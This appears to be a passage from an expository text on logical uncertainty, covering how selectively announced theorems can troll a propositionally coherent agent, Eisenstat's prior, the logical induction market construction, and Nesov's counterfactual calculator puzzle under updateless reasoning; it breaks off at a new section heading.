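Another fallback keeps the whole language but weakens coherence. A propositionally coherent agent respects only the connections that a truth table can reveal. It treats "every even number has property P" as a single unit and tracks only how "and", "or", "not" and "if" combine such units. A program can compute credences like these because it can check truth tables. The agent then conditionalizes on each theorem when someone proves it. We assume that its initial credence in every theorem is above 0.

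Someone who chooses which theorems to present can lead an agent that learns this way to almost any credences, even though the method looks sensible for a mathematician. Suppose the agent has credence one half in A and one half in B given A, and then learns that A implies B.

| A | B | Weight before | Weight after learning "A implies B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| true | false | 1/4 | out |
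| false | true or false | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The agent's credence in A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If it next learns that A implies another sentence, whose probability given A it had put at 1/2, the worlds where A is true lose half their remaining weight. Those worlds now have weight 1/6 and the others have 2/3, so its credence in A falls to 1/5. After ten such steps in all, it is 1/1,025.

Each step seems reasonable. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* compares such a step to how people may come to doubt the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, when they hear that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox. (According to this theorem, one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size.) An unexpected consequence rules out some of the ways A could have been true.

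But A need not be connected to B. If B is a theorem, "A implies B" is a theorem for every A, including true ones. Suppose the agent in the table also has credence one half in B given not-A. If the speaker then announced B, the agent would strike out the worlds where A and B are both false, and its credence in A would return to one half. The speaker misleads the agent by announcing only the weaker theorem.

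Demski's general argument, whose version for propositionally coherent agents is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant, shows that the speaker never runs out of suitable theorems:

1. The agent's credences given A are computable, and those in each sentence and its negation add up to 1. By the sorting argument, some theorem T has a credence below 0.6 given A.
2. "A implies T" is also a theorem, so the speaker can truthfully announce it.
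3. The announcement removes more than 40% of the weight on worlds where A is true, and none of the weight on worlds where A is false.
4. The agent's new credences are still computable and propositionally coherent, so the speaker can find another theorem and do it again.

Applying the same method to not-A raises the credence in A. If A is undecided, the speaker can make the agent swing forever between near-certainty and near-disbelief. The speaker can also make the agent almost certain that a theorem is false, even if someone will prove it next year. This is arguably a more serious problem than the swinging, since nobody will ever prove or refute an undecided sentence.

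Demski worries more that agents might mislead themselves, because they choose what to prove next, than that a malicious source of theorems will mislead them, since few mathematicians face one. As in Eells's example, the order in which an agent learns a finite collection of theorems doesn't affect its final credence once it has learned them all. But there are infinitely many theorems, so an agent could keep proving them forever without its credences converging. An ordinary method of searching for proofs might avoid this problem, and Demski leaves open whether credences converge for a large class of orders.

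### Eisenstat's prior and its cost

An agent that conditionalizes on "A implies B" ignores the fact that someone chose to tell it this. Demski first tried having the agent conditionalize on "the axioms prove that A implies B", but a speaker can manipulate that agent too. Sam Eisenstat found a better method, which *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) describes. It draws random sentences, as Demski's process does, but rejects a sentence only if a truth table shows that it conflicts with those already kept. This makes the credences computable. Eisenstat also treats the order of the draws as the order in which the agent hears the sentences. If the first announcement is "A implies B", the agent conditionalizes on the claim that this was the first sentence kept, not just that it appears somewhere on the list.

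Suppose that each draw has at least a 2% chance of producing A and at least a 3% chance of producing not-A. Until the announcements settle whether A is true, either sentence could come next, so the agent's credence in A stays between 0.02 and 0.97 no matter how many implications a speaker announces. The agent's credences also converge as it hears more sentences, and the limit depends only on which sentences it eventually hears, not on their order. If it eventually hears every theorem, the limit is fully coherent.

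The protection is weak for most sentences. The sentences' probabilities in a single draw add up to at most 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 1% or higher. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that for all but finitely many sentences, a speaker may still be able to move the agent's credence across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The agent also never learns that a speaker is choosing theorems selectively. After hearing a thousand theorems picked to discredit A, it still expects the next sentence to come from the same random draw.

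For the same reason, the agent is poor at finding patterns. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) calls the prior "dumb". If the sentences the agent hears follow some simple rule, it does not infer the rule from them and learns it only when someone states it.

Demski sketches an argument that a cleverer agent would face the original problem again. In the argument, an agent trusts a speaker completely and can entertain any computable hypothesis about what the speaker will eventually assert. One such hypothesis is that the speaker is listing all the theorems of arithmetic in the order a certain program finds them. If the speaker keeps doing exactly that, the agent's credence in the hypothesis rises, say to 0.9. Because the agent trusts what it hears, it must then already have a credence of at least 0.9 in every theorem. If its credences in a sentence and its negation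 also never add up to more than 1, its credence in every refutable sentence is at most 0.1. No program can compute such credences, even though predicting the speaker's next sentence may be easy.

Demski takes this as a reason not to insist on strict conditionalization. A program can compute a logical inductor, which revises its credences by a method other than conditionalizing and becomes fully coherent only in the limit.

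## Logical induction, a computable way to assign probabilities to unproved statements

A logical inductor gives every sentence a credence each day. A program can compute these credences, and no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from them while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues introduced the idea in *Logical Induction* and proved that such a program exists for any set of axioms that a program can list. The credences on a given day may be incoherent, but they come to follow patterns, which Eisenstat's prior does poorly. They can therefore become accurate about a whole series of theorems long before anyone proves them.

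### The market and its traders

The framework treats credences as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a credence of 0.75. A market is a program that each day sets a price from $0 to $1 for every sentence, and anyone may buy or sell shares at that price.

A deductive process releases sentences over time and never takes one back. In the standard example, by day n it has released every theorem that can be proved from Peano's axioms in at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to a public database.

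A trader is a program that each day issues instructions for buying and selling shares. The instructions may depend on all the prices so far, and the time the program takes to produce them for day n must grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The amounts it trades must also vary continuously with the prices, so it can't buy one share at every price below 50 cents and switch to selling one share at exactly 50 cents.

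To decide whether a trader is making money, we need to value shares in unsettled sentences. We call a world open on day n if it gives every sentence a truth value, obeys the truth tables for "and", "or", "not" and "if", and makes every sentence released so far true. Many open worlds are logically impossible, like Hacking's personally possible worlds. In each open world, the trader's cash and shares have a definite value. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day and every world open on that day, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

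Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The deductive process releases the sentence on day 10. By the end of day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, which it would lose in an open world where the sentence is false. From day 10 every share is worth $1 in every open world, so the trader is $5 ahead that day and gains another 50 cents each day after that. It never risks more than $4.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

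A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. The sequence of prices is then a logical inductor.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. A trader spends $5 on ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each. Once the process releases "A or B", at least one of them is true in every open world, so the shares are together worth at least $10. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could repeat the purchase forever.

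### How the criterion weakens the Dutch book condition

A single bet on the wrong parity of the googolth digit is enough for an ordinary Dutch book, even if nobody can compute the digit. The logical induction criterion allows this loss and any other limited loss. It would also allow Carol's credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8 for a thousand days, provided the market eventually stopped offering prices like them.

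Restricting the criterion to efficient traders does not exclude traders with built-in answers, since, as Parikh pointed out, a trivial program can answer any single question. Some trader has the parity of the googolth digit built into it and can profit from a market that prices both parities at one half. Its profit is limited, because the deductive process will eventually release the answer and the price will then approach the truth. A finite program can store only finitely many answers, so to make unlimited money it has to use a pattern. The criterion requires prices to reflect any pattern that an efficient program can use in this way.

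### Pricing the digits of pi

Let sentence n be "the 10^n-th digit of pi is a 7". The hundredth sentence, for example, is about the googolth digit. These sentences are easy to write down, but for large n, no trader using known methods could compute the digit on day n. Assume that one in ten of these digits is a 7, and that no efficient method, even one that uses the prices, can select an infinite subset of them in which 7s have a different frequency.

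Suppose that on each day n the market prices sentence n at 50 cents. A trader can exploit this market by selling one share, waiting until the deductive process settles that digit, and then repeating this with the current day's sentence. Each sale brings in 50 cents and costs $1 if the digit is a 7. After k settled bets, in m of which the digit was a 7, the trader has made 0.5k − m dollars. With 100 bets and ten 7s, that is $40.

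The trader could fall behind at first, since three 7s in a row would cost it $1.50. But because the proportion of 7s approaches one tenth, its total eventually climbs by about 40 cents per bet. Its gains therefore grow without limit, and there is a limit to how far behind it ever falls, even counting the one unsettled bet, which can lose at most another 50 cents.

The trader has to wait between sales. If it sold a share every day, unsettled bets would pile up, because each digit takes much longer to compute than the one before. In some open world all the unsettled digits would be 7s, so the trader's possible losses would grow without limit. It would then not count as exploiting the market, even if it made money on almost every bet.

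The same method works against any price that exceeds 10 cents by some fixed margin infinitely often. At 12 cents, the trader would gain 2 cents per bet on average. To make its trades vary continuously with the price, it can sell nothing at 11 cents or below, a whole share at 12 cents or above, and part of a share in between. Another trader can buy shares when the price is too low. In a logical inductor, the price of sentence n on day n must therefore approach 0.1. The price of each particular sentence still goes to 0 or 1 once the process has settled it.

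This supplies part of the principle missing from Personal Probabilism and from Dogramaci's norms, both of which allow someone who has calculated nothing to be 99% sure that a distant digit is odd. If odd and even digits are equally common and equally unpredictable, a trader could exploit a market that always priced "odd" at 99 cents. But this argument works only for an endless series of digits. Pricing "odd" at 99 cents for the googolth digit alone would not violate the criterion.

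### Constructing the prices

The program that computes a logical inductor simulates all the traders and finds prices at which they can't gain much between them. It has four steps:

1. List the traders. The program goes through every pairing of a program with a time limit of the allowed kind. If a program has not produced valid instructions within its limit, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list.
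2. Cap their losses. Each trader gets copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. If a day's trades could take a copy's losses beyond its budget in some open world, the program scales those trades down. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly as the original would.
3. Combine them. The program multiplies the trades of the kth trader's copy with budget b by 1/2^(k+b) and adds everything up. The kth trader starts only on day k, which keeps each day's calculation finite.
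4. Set the prices. The program looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing in any world.

The caps matter because one trader's endless losses could otherwise cancel another's endless gains. With these weights, the copies' losses can never total more than $2. If any trader exploited the market, one of its copies would still make unlimited gains after the scaling, so the combined trader would exploit the market too. It is therefore enough to find prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

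For a single sentence, if the combined trader would buy at 40 cents and sell at 60 cents, continuity guarantees a price in between at which it does neither. With many sentences, the amount it buys of one may depend on the prices of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a solid cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was.

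Here a point of the cube is a list of prices for the sentences that the combined trader might trade that day. The map raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, but keeps every price between 0 and 1. At a point the map does not move, the trader either leaves each sentence alone, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0, so its trades cannot make money in any world.

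These exact prices may be irrational numbers, so the program tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2^n dollars on day n in any world. Over all days, the combined trader gains at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list of traders.

### What the prices converge to

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of their theorems by describing a trader that would exploit any market for which the theorem failed. For example, if a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so each of its prices converges.

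Convergence solves one of the problems with conditionalizing on theorems. Demski's speaker could push a propositionally coherent agent's credence in an undecided sentence up and down forever by choosing which theorems to announce. A logical inductor's price can't keep swinging, because a trader would profit from the swings. Since the program that sets the prices uses only the sentences released so far, this holds even if the speaker chooses each theorem after seeing that day's prices.

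The limiting prices are coherent, equal 1 for every theorem, and lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every undecided sentence. To see why the price of an undecided sentence can't reach 0, suppose a trader spends 50 cents on one share when the price falls below 50 cents, then 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. The trader never spends more than $1 in total. If the price approached 0, the trader would keep buying shares, and since some open world always makes the sentence true, the trader's possible gains would have no limit.

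These limiting prices have the first three properties that no computable credences can combine, but a program can only approach the prices. Mercier and colleagues complain that limit-computable credences are useless in practice, and this applies to the limiting prices. But an agent would use the daily prices, which are computable, and the more distinctive theorems are about those.

The limiting prices also fail Gaifman's condition. If Peano's axioms are consistent, their consistency cannot be proved from them. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as n increases. But the price of "there is no proof of a contradiction of any length" stays below 1 even in the limit.

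### Learning patterns before the proofs arrive

A slow program may output 0, 1 or 2 on every input even though the axioms can't prove that it always does. For each n, the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, because running the program proves it. The price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, even if the program needs billions more years to finish on that input. If the price kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make more than 10 cents.

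The same holds for any series of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proving them. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably believe new ones that he could not yet prove.

Prices also develop a kind of approximate coherence, meaning that they come to reflect logical connections between sentences whose truth is still unknown. Exactly one of the ten claims "the 10^n-th digit is 0", "the 10^n-th digit is 1" and so on is true, so their prices on day n approach a total of $1. If the total stayed at 90 cents, a trader could buy one share in each and be sure of a 10-cent profit.

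Calibration is harder to guarantee. Among sentences priced at about 80 cents on the relevant days, the proportion that are true approaches about 80%, but only if that proportion converges. Suppose that sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and that each cluster has its own very distant digit of pi, with all its sentences true if the digit is even and false if it is odd. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence, but if all the sentences in a cluster of a billion are true, at least 90% of the sentences up to the end of that cluster are true. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price in such a series still approaches 50 cents if efficient methods can't predict the clusters, even though the proportion of true sentences may be far from half at many points along the way.

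The sentences can be about the market itself. If the price of a sentence on day n is comfortably above 70 cents, the claim that it is above 70 cents also comes to have a price near $1 on that day. A sentence that amounts to "my price on day n is below 80 cents" is harder to price. It is true and worth $1 if its price is below 80 cents, and false and worth nothing otherwise. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents would leave no stable price. Continuity rules out such a trader, and the price of the nth such sentence on day n approaches 80 cents so closely that efficient traders can't tell which side of 80 cents it is on.

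A logical inductor also comes to satisfy a version of the averaging test that Huttegger uses to distinguish learning from other changes in credence. As n grows, the probability it assigns on day n to the nth sentence in an efficiently generated sequence approaches its current expectation of the probability it will assign that sentence on a chosen later day. So it won't keep assigning such sentences a probability of 30% while expecting to assign them 60% the next day.

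### What the criterion does not guarantee

All of these theorems allow any finite number of mistakes. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change every price on day 23 to 0, or replace the prices for the first googol days with nonsense. The criterion therefore never rules out a particular credence on a particular day.

A particular program that follows the construction does only slightly better. Suppose one copy of a trader has a weight of 1/2^20 in the combined trader and makes 20 cents whenever a certain price swings from low to high. The combined trader can gain at most $1 and the other copies can lose at most $2, so this copy's weighted gains can't exceed $3. That still allows nearly 16 million swings. Waiting for bets to be settled adds to the delay. If the process settles the mth digit of pi on day m, a trader that bets on the 100th digit on day 2 has to wait until day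 100. If it then bets on the googolth digit, it has to wait until day googol. Cleverer traders could place many small bets at once, but the theorems put no useful limit on how long good prices take to appear.

FairBot is a program that can read another program's source code, and it cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. A version with limited time may find no proof either way. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that it could meanwhile take its degree of confidence from the probability a logical inductor assigns to "the opponent cooperates". But a single encounter needs a good estimate for one sentence on one day, which the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee. The suggestion is more convincing for a program that has already encountered a long series of similar opponents and observed what they did.

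The construction is also far too slow to run on realistic problems, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Each day it searches through lists of fractions, and for each list it checks every combination of truth values for the sentences under consideration. It also doesn't select which questions to work on. An agent that needs to know one digit by noon can't direct the program to work on that digit, so the program doesn't help with Good's question of which calculations are worth the effort.

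One way to get a guarantee for today's credences is to set a much weaker requirement. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) considers traders that can combine only a few logically related sentences, and measures the largest profit they can guarantee from $1 of bets. A trader limited to two sentences can't make a sure profit from Carol's credences, but a trader that can use three can make about 6.7 cents by buying a third of a share in each of X and Y and selling a third of a share in "X or Y". For any fixed limit on the number of sentences, a program can check for such profits efficiently, whereas checking a whole set of credences for coherence is, in general, as hard as the tautology problem.

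Dragonevskiy applied this test to language models. The models' credences were close to coherent within one question format, but traders could make sure profits of up to 15 cents per dollar by exploiting changes of format and negated questions. Training against the traders cut the profits from negation about a hundredfold. In half of the runs, though, the credences became uninformative, and Dragonevskiy had to add a separate reward for calibration. Coherence alone isn't enough. If a model prices both "this digit of pi is 7" and "this digit of pi is not 7" at 50 cents, none of these traders can be sure of a profit, because none of them takes earlier digits into account. A logical inductor has to learn from those digits, but may take a very long time.

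A market can violate the criterion by setting correct prices too soon. Suppose a market gives every sentence about the 10^n-th digits its correct price, 0 or 1, from the start. A trader can then collect shares in the false sentences for free. Until the deductive process refutes these sentences, some open world makes them all true, and the trader's number of shares in unrefuted sentences keeps growing. The trader therefore exploits the market, because it has no possible losses and unlimited possible gains.

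That result is defensible if the market only guessed the digits, since a lucky guess doesn't justify certainty about a theorem, but it seems wrong if the market calculated them. The obvious fix is for the deductive process to release those calculations too. The criterion therefore tests prices against a particular supply of settled facts, and an agent using it has to decide which facts go into that supply.

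### Deduced and observed facts as incoming data

Although logical induction was designed for mathematics, it can also learn from experience, because the definition of a deductive process does not require its sentences to be theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues add sentences to the language that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. These can stand for observations, such as whether a detector clicked on each day. They show that the limiting price of any sequence of such observations is at least a fixed fraction of the probability given by Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction. Solomonoff's method considers every program that might be generating the data, favours shorter programs, and is uncomputable.

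Take the sealed box that flashes red or green. The process can first release the rule "if this is a pi box, it flashes red exactly when the googolth digit is odd". When the box flashes red, the process releases "the box flashed red", which closes every world where it flashed green. If someone then calculates the digit, the process releases "the digit is odd" and closes every world where it is even. A share in either sentence is then worth $1 in every open world, and the market keeps no record of which fact came from looking and which from calculating. This agrees with Pettigrew's view that observation and deduction both work by shrinking the set of open worlds. (Strictly, the main theorems require a program to be able to generate everything the process releases, which rules out truly random observations. Garrabrant and colleagues note that one can build a logical inductor that receives a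 random bit each day.)

Pettigrew's agent then scales up the weights on the remaining worlds, whereas a logical inductor finds each day's prices by a new search. Today's prices may not give sensible conditional credences. If "A and B" costs 12 cents and B costs 1 cent, dividing one by the other gives A a probability of 1,200% given B. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such ratios at 1 and prove that the capped conditional prices given B form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus B. But when the process releases B, tomorrow's prices need not match today's conditional ones. Two agents that learn the same facts about the box in different orders will have the same open worlds but may have different prices. An agent can also go back to the prices from an early day, before the process released a fact, and some proposals for choosing policies use this.

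The two kinds of fact do differ in how far traders can anticipate them. A trader with time to compute a digit can bet on it before the process releases the answer, and its bets push the price towards the truth, but no amount of computing reveals how a fair coin will land. This difference disappears for digits that no trader has time to compute. With probability 1, a sequence of random tosses is unpredictable in the same way that the theorem about pi assumes the digits are. On the relevant days, "the 10^n-th digit is odd" and "toss n lands heads" therefore both have prices close to one half. One half is the intuitive answer for both, although coherence allows it only for the coin.

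A released sentence stays settled forever, so the process must not release mistakes. If it released Shanks's incorrect 528th decimal of pi as a fact, and later released the correct digit once it was proved, no open world would remain. It is safer to release only "the calculation gave a 7" and let the market set the price of "the digit is a 7". If the calculations are right 99% of the time, the errors have no pattern that an efficient trader can use, and proofs eventually settle the digits, then the price on day n of "the nth calculation was right" approaches 99 cents as n grows.

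## Using a calculator's answer when reasoning about a counterfactual case

A calculator that is right 99% of the time can make its user 99% sure of a mathematical fact. In 2011 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory, published Counterfactual Calculation, a puzzle about whether the user can still rely on that fact when thinking about a case in which the calculator displayed something else.

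A student taking a test has to say whether Q is even or odd, where Q is a formula for a whole number. Q is too complicated to work out by hand, and the student has no reason to expect one answer more than the other. The student's calculator is right 99% of the time. Its errors are random, so it could give a different answer if the student entered the same formula again. The student types in Q, sees "even" and writes "even" on the answer sheet.

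Then Omega appears, a being that always tells the truth and can do whatever it says it will. Omega asks the student what to write on the answer sheet in the cases where the student typed the same formula into the same calculator on the same occasion, but the calculator displayed "odd". In those cases, Omega itself will fill in the sheet with whatever the student says now. Should the student say "even" or "odd"?

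### The case for each answer

Most people's first answer is "even", and the reasoning behind it is short:

1. The student is 99% sure that Q is even.
2. Q is the same formula in the other cases, and a formula can't be even in one case and odd in another.
3. So the student should be 99% sure that Q is also even in the cases where the calculator displayed "odd", and that the calculator was wrong there.
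4. So Omega should write "even".

The argument for "odd" uses updateless reasoning, which means choosing the policy that is best by one's earlier probabilities, without conditioning on what one has since learned. A policy specifies an action for everything the agent might observe. The idea comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it out as a procedure. Before using any input, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible policy and selects the best one. When the input arrives, the agent looks up the action that policy assigns to it.

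Comparing whole policies can give better results than choosing each action separately. In an example from the reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice if the coin had landed the other way. An agent that considers one action at a time might take the $10 because it expects it would have taken $10 in the other case, while an agent that compares policies always takes the $20.

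Updateless reasoning often recommends the same actions as conditionalization. Dai describes an agent that watches someone draw balls from an urn containing five red and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red and is scored on its accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, as a conditionalizing agent would. That proportion is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn.

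In Nesov's puzzle, the two methods seem to give different answers. Before the student used the calculator, each parity had a probability of one half and the calculator could show either one, so there were four kinds of case.

| Q is | Calculator displays | Probability beforehand | Sheet if the student tells Omega "odd" | Sheet if the student tells Omega "even" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | "even" | 49.5% | right | right |
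| even | "odd" | 0.5% | wrong | right |
| odd | "odd" | 49.5% | right | wrong |
| odd | "even" | 0.5% | wrong | wrong |

Suppose a right answer scores 100 and a wrong one scores 0. If the student tells Omega "odd", the sheet matches the display in each case, so the expected score is 99. If the student tells Omega "even", the sheet reads "even" in each case, and the expected score is 50. A student who reasons updatelessly therefore answers "odd".

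### How much arithmetic the earlier probabilities should contain

The table assigns a probability of one half to Q being even. A coherent agent would have known the parity of Q from the start, and if Q is even, the policy of always writing "even" would have scored 100. So updateless reasoning recommends "odd" only if the agent's earlier probabilities don't account for some mathematical facts.

Suppose the student had noticed that Q is the product of three complicated numbers. A product is odd only if all its factors are odd, so the student might reasonably have started with a probability of 7/8 that Q is even. Telling Omega "even" would then score 87.5, which is still less than 99. But if an earlier check had made the student 99.9% sure that Q was even, "even" would score 99.9 and be the better policy. Saying "even" is better whenever the earlier probability of an even Q is above 99%, the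 calculator's reliability.

It is not obvious which of the student's thoughts belong to the earlier probabilities and which count as things learned since. Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026) defends updateless reasoning but calls this one of the main philosophical questions for its supporters. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski adds that there is no apparent line between an agent that has thought too little before choosing a policy and one that has thought too much. In Nesov's puzzle, one half is a natural starting point because the student had done no calculation before using the calculator, but real reasoners rarely start with so little.

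### Carrying the 99% into another case

The two arguments differ on step 3, where the student takes a credence based on seeing "even" and applies it to cases where the calculator displayed "odd".

There are two ways to suppose something, which the philosopher Ernest Adams illustrated with a pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy. Nearly everyone accepts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Eva, Shear and Fitelson explain in *Four Approaches to Supposition* (2022) that the first kind, indicative supposition, is about what we would expect if we learned that something was true. The second, subjunctive supposition, is about how things would be if it were true, whether or not we knew.

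The student can make both kinds of supposition about the calculator:

- "If the calculator displayed 'odd' and I misread it, Q is probably odd."
- "If the calculator had displayed 'odd', it would probably have been wrong."

Both sound correct, and each matches a standard rule for credences. The first follows from conditionalization. For the second, the student can't condition on a display of "odd", because they are now certain it was "even", so they have to go back to their earlier probabilities. Under those, there is a 50% chance that the calculator displays "odd" and a 49.5% chance that it displays "odd" and Q is odd, which makes an odd Q 99% likely given that display.

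Imaging, a rule that David Lewis introduced in 1976, handles counterfactual suppositions. It moves the probability of each world where the supposition is false to the most similar world where it is true. The student now assigns 99% probability to a world where Q is even and the display is "even". The most similar world with a display of "odd" has the same Q, so the 99% moves there, and Q remains 99% likely to be even.

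The reason the display was different also matters. If Omega had asked about cases where somebody tampered with the display to change "even" to "odd", the new display would be no evidence about Q. Both arguments would then recommend "even", since the calculator's own answer was "even" in those cases too. In Nesov's puzzle, the calculator works as it ordinarily does, so "odd" usually appears because Q is odd.

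The usual way of working out counterfactuals in causal models, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is to update on what actually happened and only then change the one fact. Like imaging, it gives the result that Q is probably even. Some readers of the puzzle concluded instead that the student should have no opinion about Q in the other cases. They reached a credence of one half by treating the display as set from outside, which cuts its link with Q, and by also setting aside what the student had seen.

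### The objection that Q cannot change

Updateless reasoning recommends "odd" because of the third row of the table, in which Q is odd and the calculator correctly displays "odd". Critics of this answer point out that this case is impossible if Q is even. So either the student saw a correct display and the calculator was wrong in all the cases Omega is asking about, or the student saw an error and the calculator was right in all of them. Since the student is 99% sure of the first, the critics conclude that Omega should write "even".

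This is the strongest objection to Nesov's answer, but it does not show that the calculation is wrong. The table never combines an even Q in the student's case with an odd Q in another. If Q is even, telling Omega "even" scores 100 and telling it "odd" scores 99. If Q is odd, the scores are 0 and 99. A student reasoning updatelessly does not use the display to choose between these two possibilities, and so gives them equal weight.

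A student who does use the display should give even and odd Q weights of 99% and 1%. Telling Omega "even" has an expected score of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99. Telling it "odd" scores 99 whichever parity Q has, so the two answers tie. Q is probably even, but in that case the calculator would display "odd" only 1% of the time, so telling Omega "even" would get few extra sheets right. If Q is odd, which is unlikely, the calculator would display "odd" 99% of the time, and telling Omega "even" would make all of those sheets wrong.

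Accepting that Q cannot change is therefore not enough to make "even" the better answer. The student also has to care just as much about the sheets in the other cases if those cases would be rare as if they would be common. This is a natural reading of Omega's question, which seems to be about one sheet in one situation, but Nesov meant all the possible cases that fit the description.

Demski's distinction between two types of updatelessness helps explain why the student may feel free to choose either attitude. In some problems, reasoning from earlier probabilities makes the agent better off in its actual situation. In others, it benefits only versions of the agent that observed something different, and the agent no longer believes those versions exist. Nesov's puzzle is of the second type, because the student's own sheet already reads "even" and nothing they tell Omega will change their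 mark.

### How Omega chooses whom to ask

So far, Omega has asked only students who see "even". Suppose instead that it may appear after either display, and that it copies the student's answer only to cases with the same Q and the opposite display. We can then compare the policy of insisting on the answer on one's own display with the policy of deferring to the display in the other cases.

Suppose there are 100 cases with the same Q, and the calculator is right in 99 of them. Omega picks one case at random and asks the student there. If students defer, every sheet matches its own display, so 99 are right. If students insist, there is a 99% chance that Omega picks a case with a correct display. The student's answer then corrects the one wrong sheet, so all 100 are right. There is a 1% chance that Omega picks the case with the error. The student's answer then makes the other 99 sheets wrong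 too, so none are right. The average is again 99, so the two policies do equally well on average.

Deferring and insisting still differ in risk. Deferring always leaves exactly one sheet wrong, while insisting usually leaves none wrong but occasionally leaves them all wrong. One reader preferred deferring for this reason, but a student who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either.

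Other rules give other results.

| Whom Omega asks, and where it writes the answer | Expected score for insisting | Expected score for deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Students who see "even"; it writes on every sheet where the display was "odd", whatever the parity of Q | 50 | 99 |
| A student in a random case; it writes on sheets with the same Q and the opposite display | 99 | 99 |
| As in the row above, but Omega is equally likely to pick a correct display or an error | 50 | 99 |
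| Students in every case; it replaces each answer with the one from the opposite display | 1 | 99 |

In the last row, insisting does badly because it replaces the answers of students who saw the correct answer with the answer of students who saw an error. Deferring always scores 99 because each sheet still matches its own display.

"Odd" is thus clearly the better answer if the student judges policies by the earlier probabilities and Omega follows the rule in the first row. If the student uses their current probabilities, or Omega asks a random student and copies the answer only where Q is the same, that advantage disappears. "Even" is clearly better only if the student also gives the other cases the same importance however rare they are, or was already more than 99% sure before using the calculator.

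### A coin in a box

The puzzle has the same structure if a coin replaces the mathematics. Someone shakes a sealed box containing a coin. A scanner that is right 99% of the time shows "heads", and Omega asks what to write in the cases where the coin landed the same way but the scanner showed "tails". Replacing "even" with "heads" and "odd" with "tails" in the table of four cases changes none of the numbers, and Nesov agreed that the two versions do not differ in any important way.

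Nesov used a formula because people usually think logical knowledge applies everywhere, while they expect a scanner reading to apply only to the situation they are in. If the same answer is right for both the formula and the scanner reading, that distinction needs some other defence.

The versions differ if Omega asks directly about the fact instead of the display. Omega can offer to write something in all cases where the coin landed tails, and such cases are possible. If it offers to write something in all cases where Q is odd, and Q is in fact even, no such cases exist. Nesov thinks Omega can still make this offer honestly and would keep its word by doing nothing.

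### A theorem prover that runs out of time

A variant of the problem replaces the calculator with a theorem prover that has never been wrong. The student asks it to prove that Q is even. It displays "working" until it finds an answer, and nobody can predict how long that will take. The student plans to wait five minutes and then guess, but after four minutes the display changes to "proven". Omega asks what to write in the cases where the prover was still working after five minutes.

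Any answer but "even" seems perverse, because the student has just learned that there is a proof. Nesov answers that Omega should write whatever the student would write with no result on the display, and since that would be a guess, both answers are equally good.

Suppose the prover finishes in time in 80% of cases, whatever the parity of Q. Under the earlier probabilities, a student who relies on the prover when it finishes has an expected score of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90, whichever answer Omega writes in the unfinished cases. The policies tie, so the student has no updateless reason against "even", and their present knowledge is a good reason for it.

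If Omega instead copies the prover's result from finished cases to unfinished ones with the same Q, students who pass the result on will score 100, while those who guess will still score 90. With the unreliable calculator, passing on one's own answer under a similar rule only produced a tie. Passing the result on helps here because the prover makes no mistakes that could spread to other sheets.

Omega could also ask about a case in which the prover displayed "disproven". The puzzle rules out Omega lying, so either arithmetic is inconsistent or the prover can make mistakes. If the prover can make mistakes, it could have made one in the student's own case. The problem is then much like the original one with a more reliable calculator, and Nesov would again write "odd".

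### A proof against an old calculator

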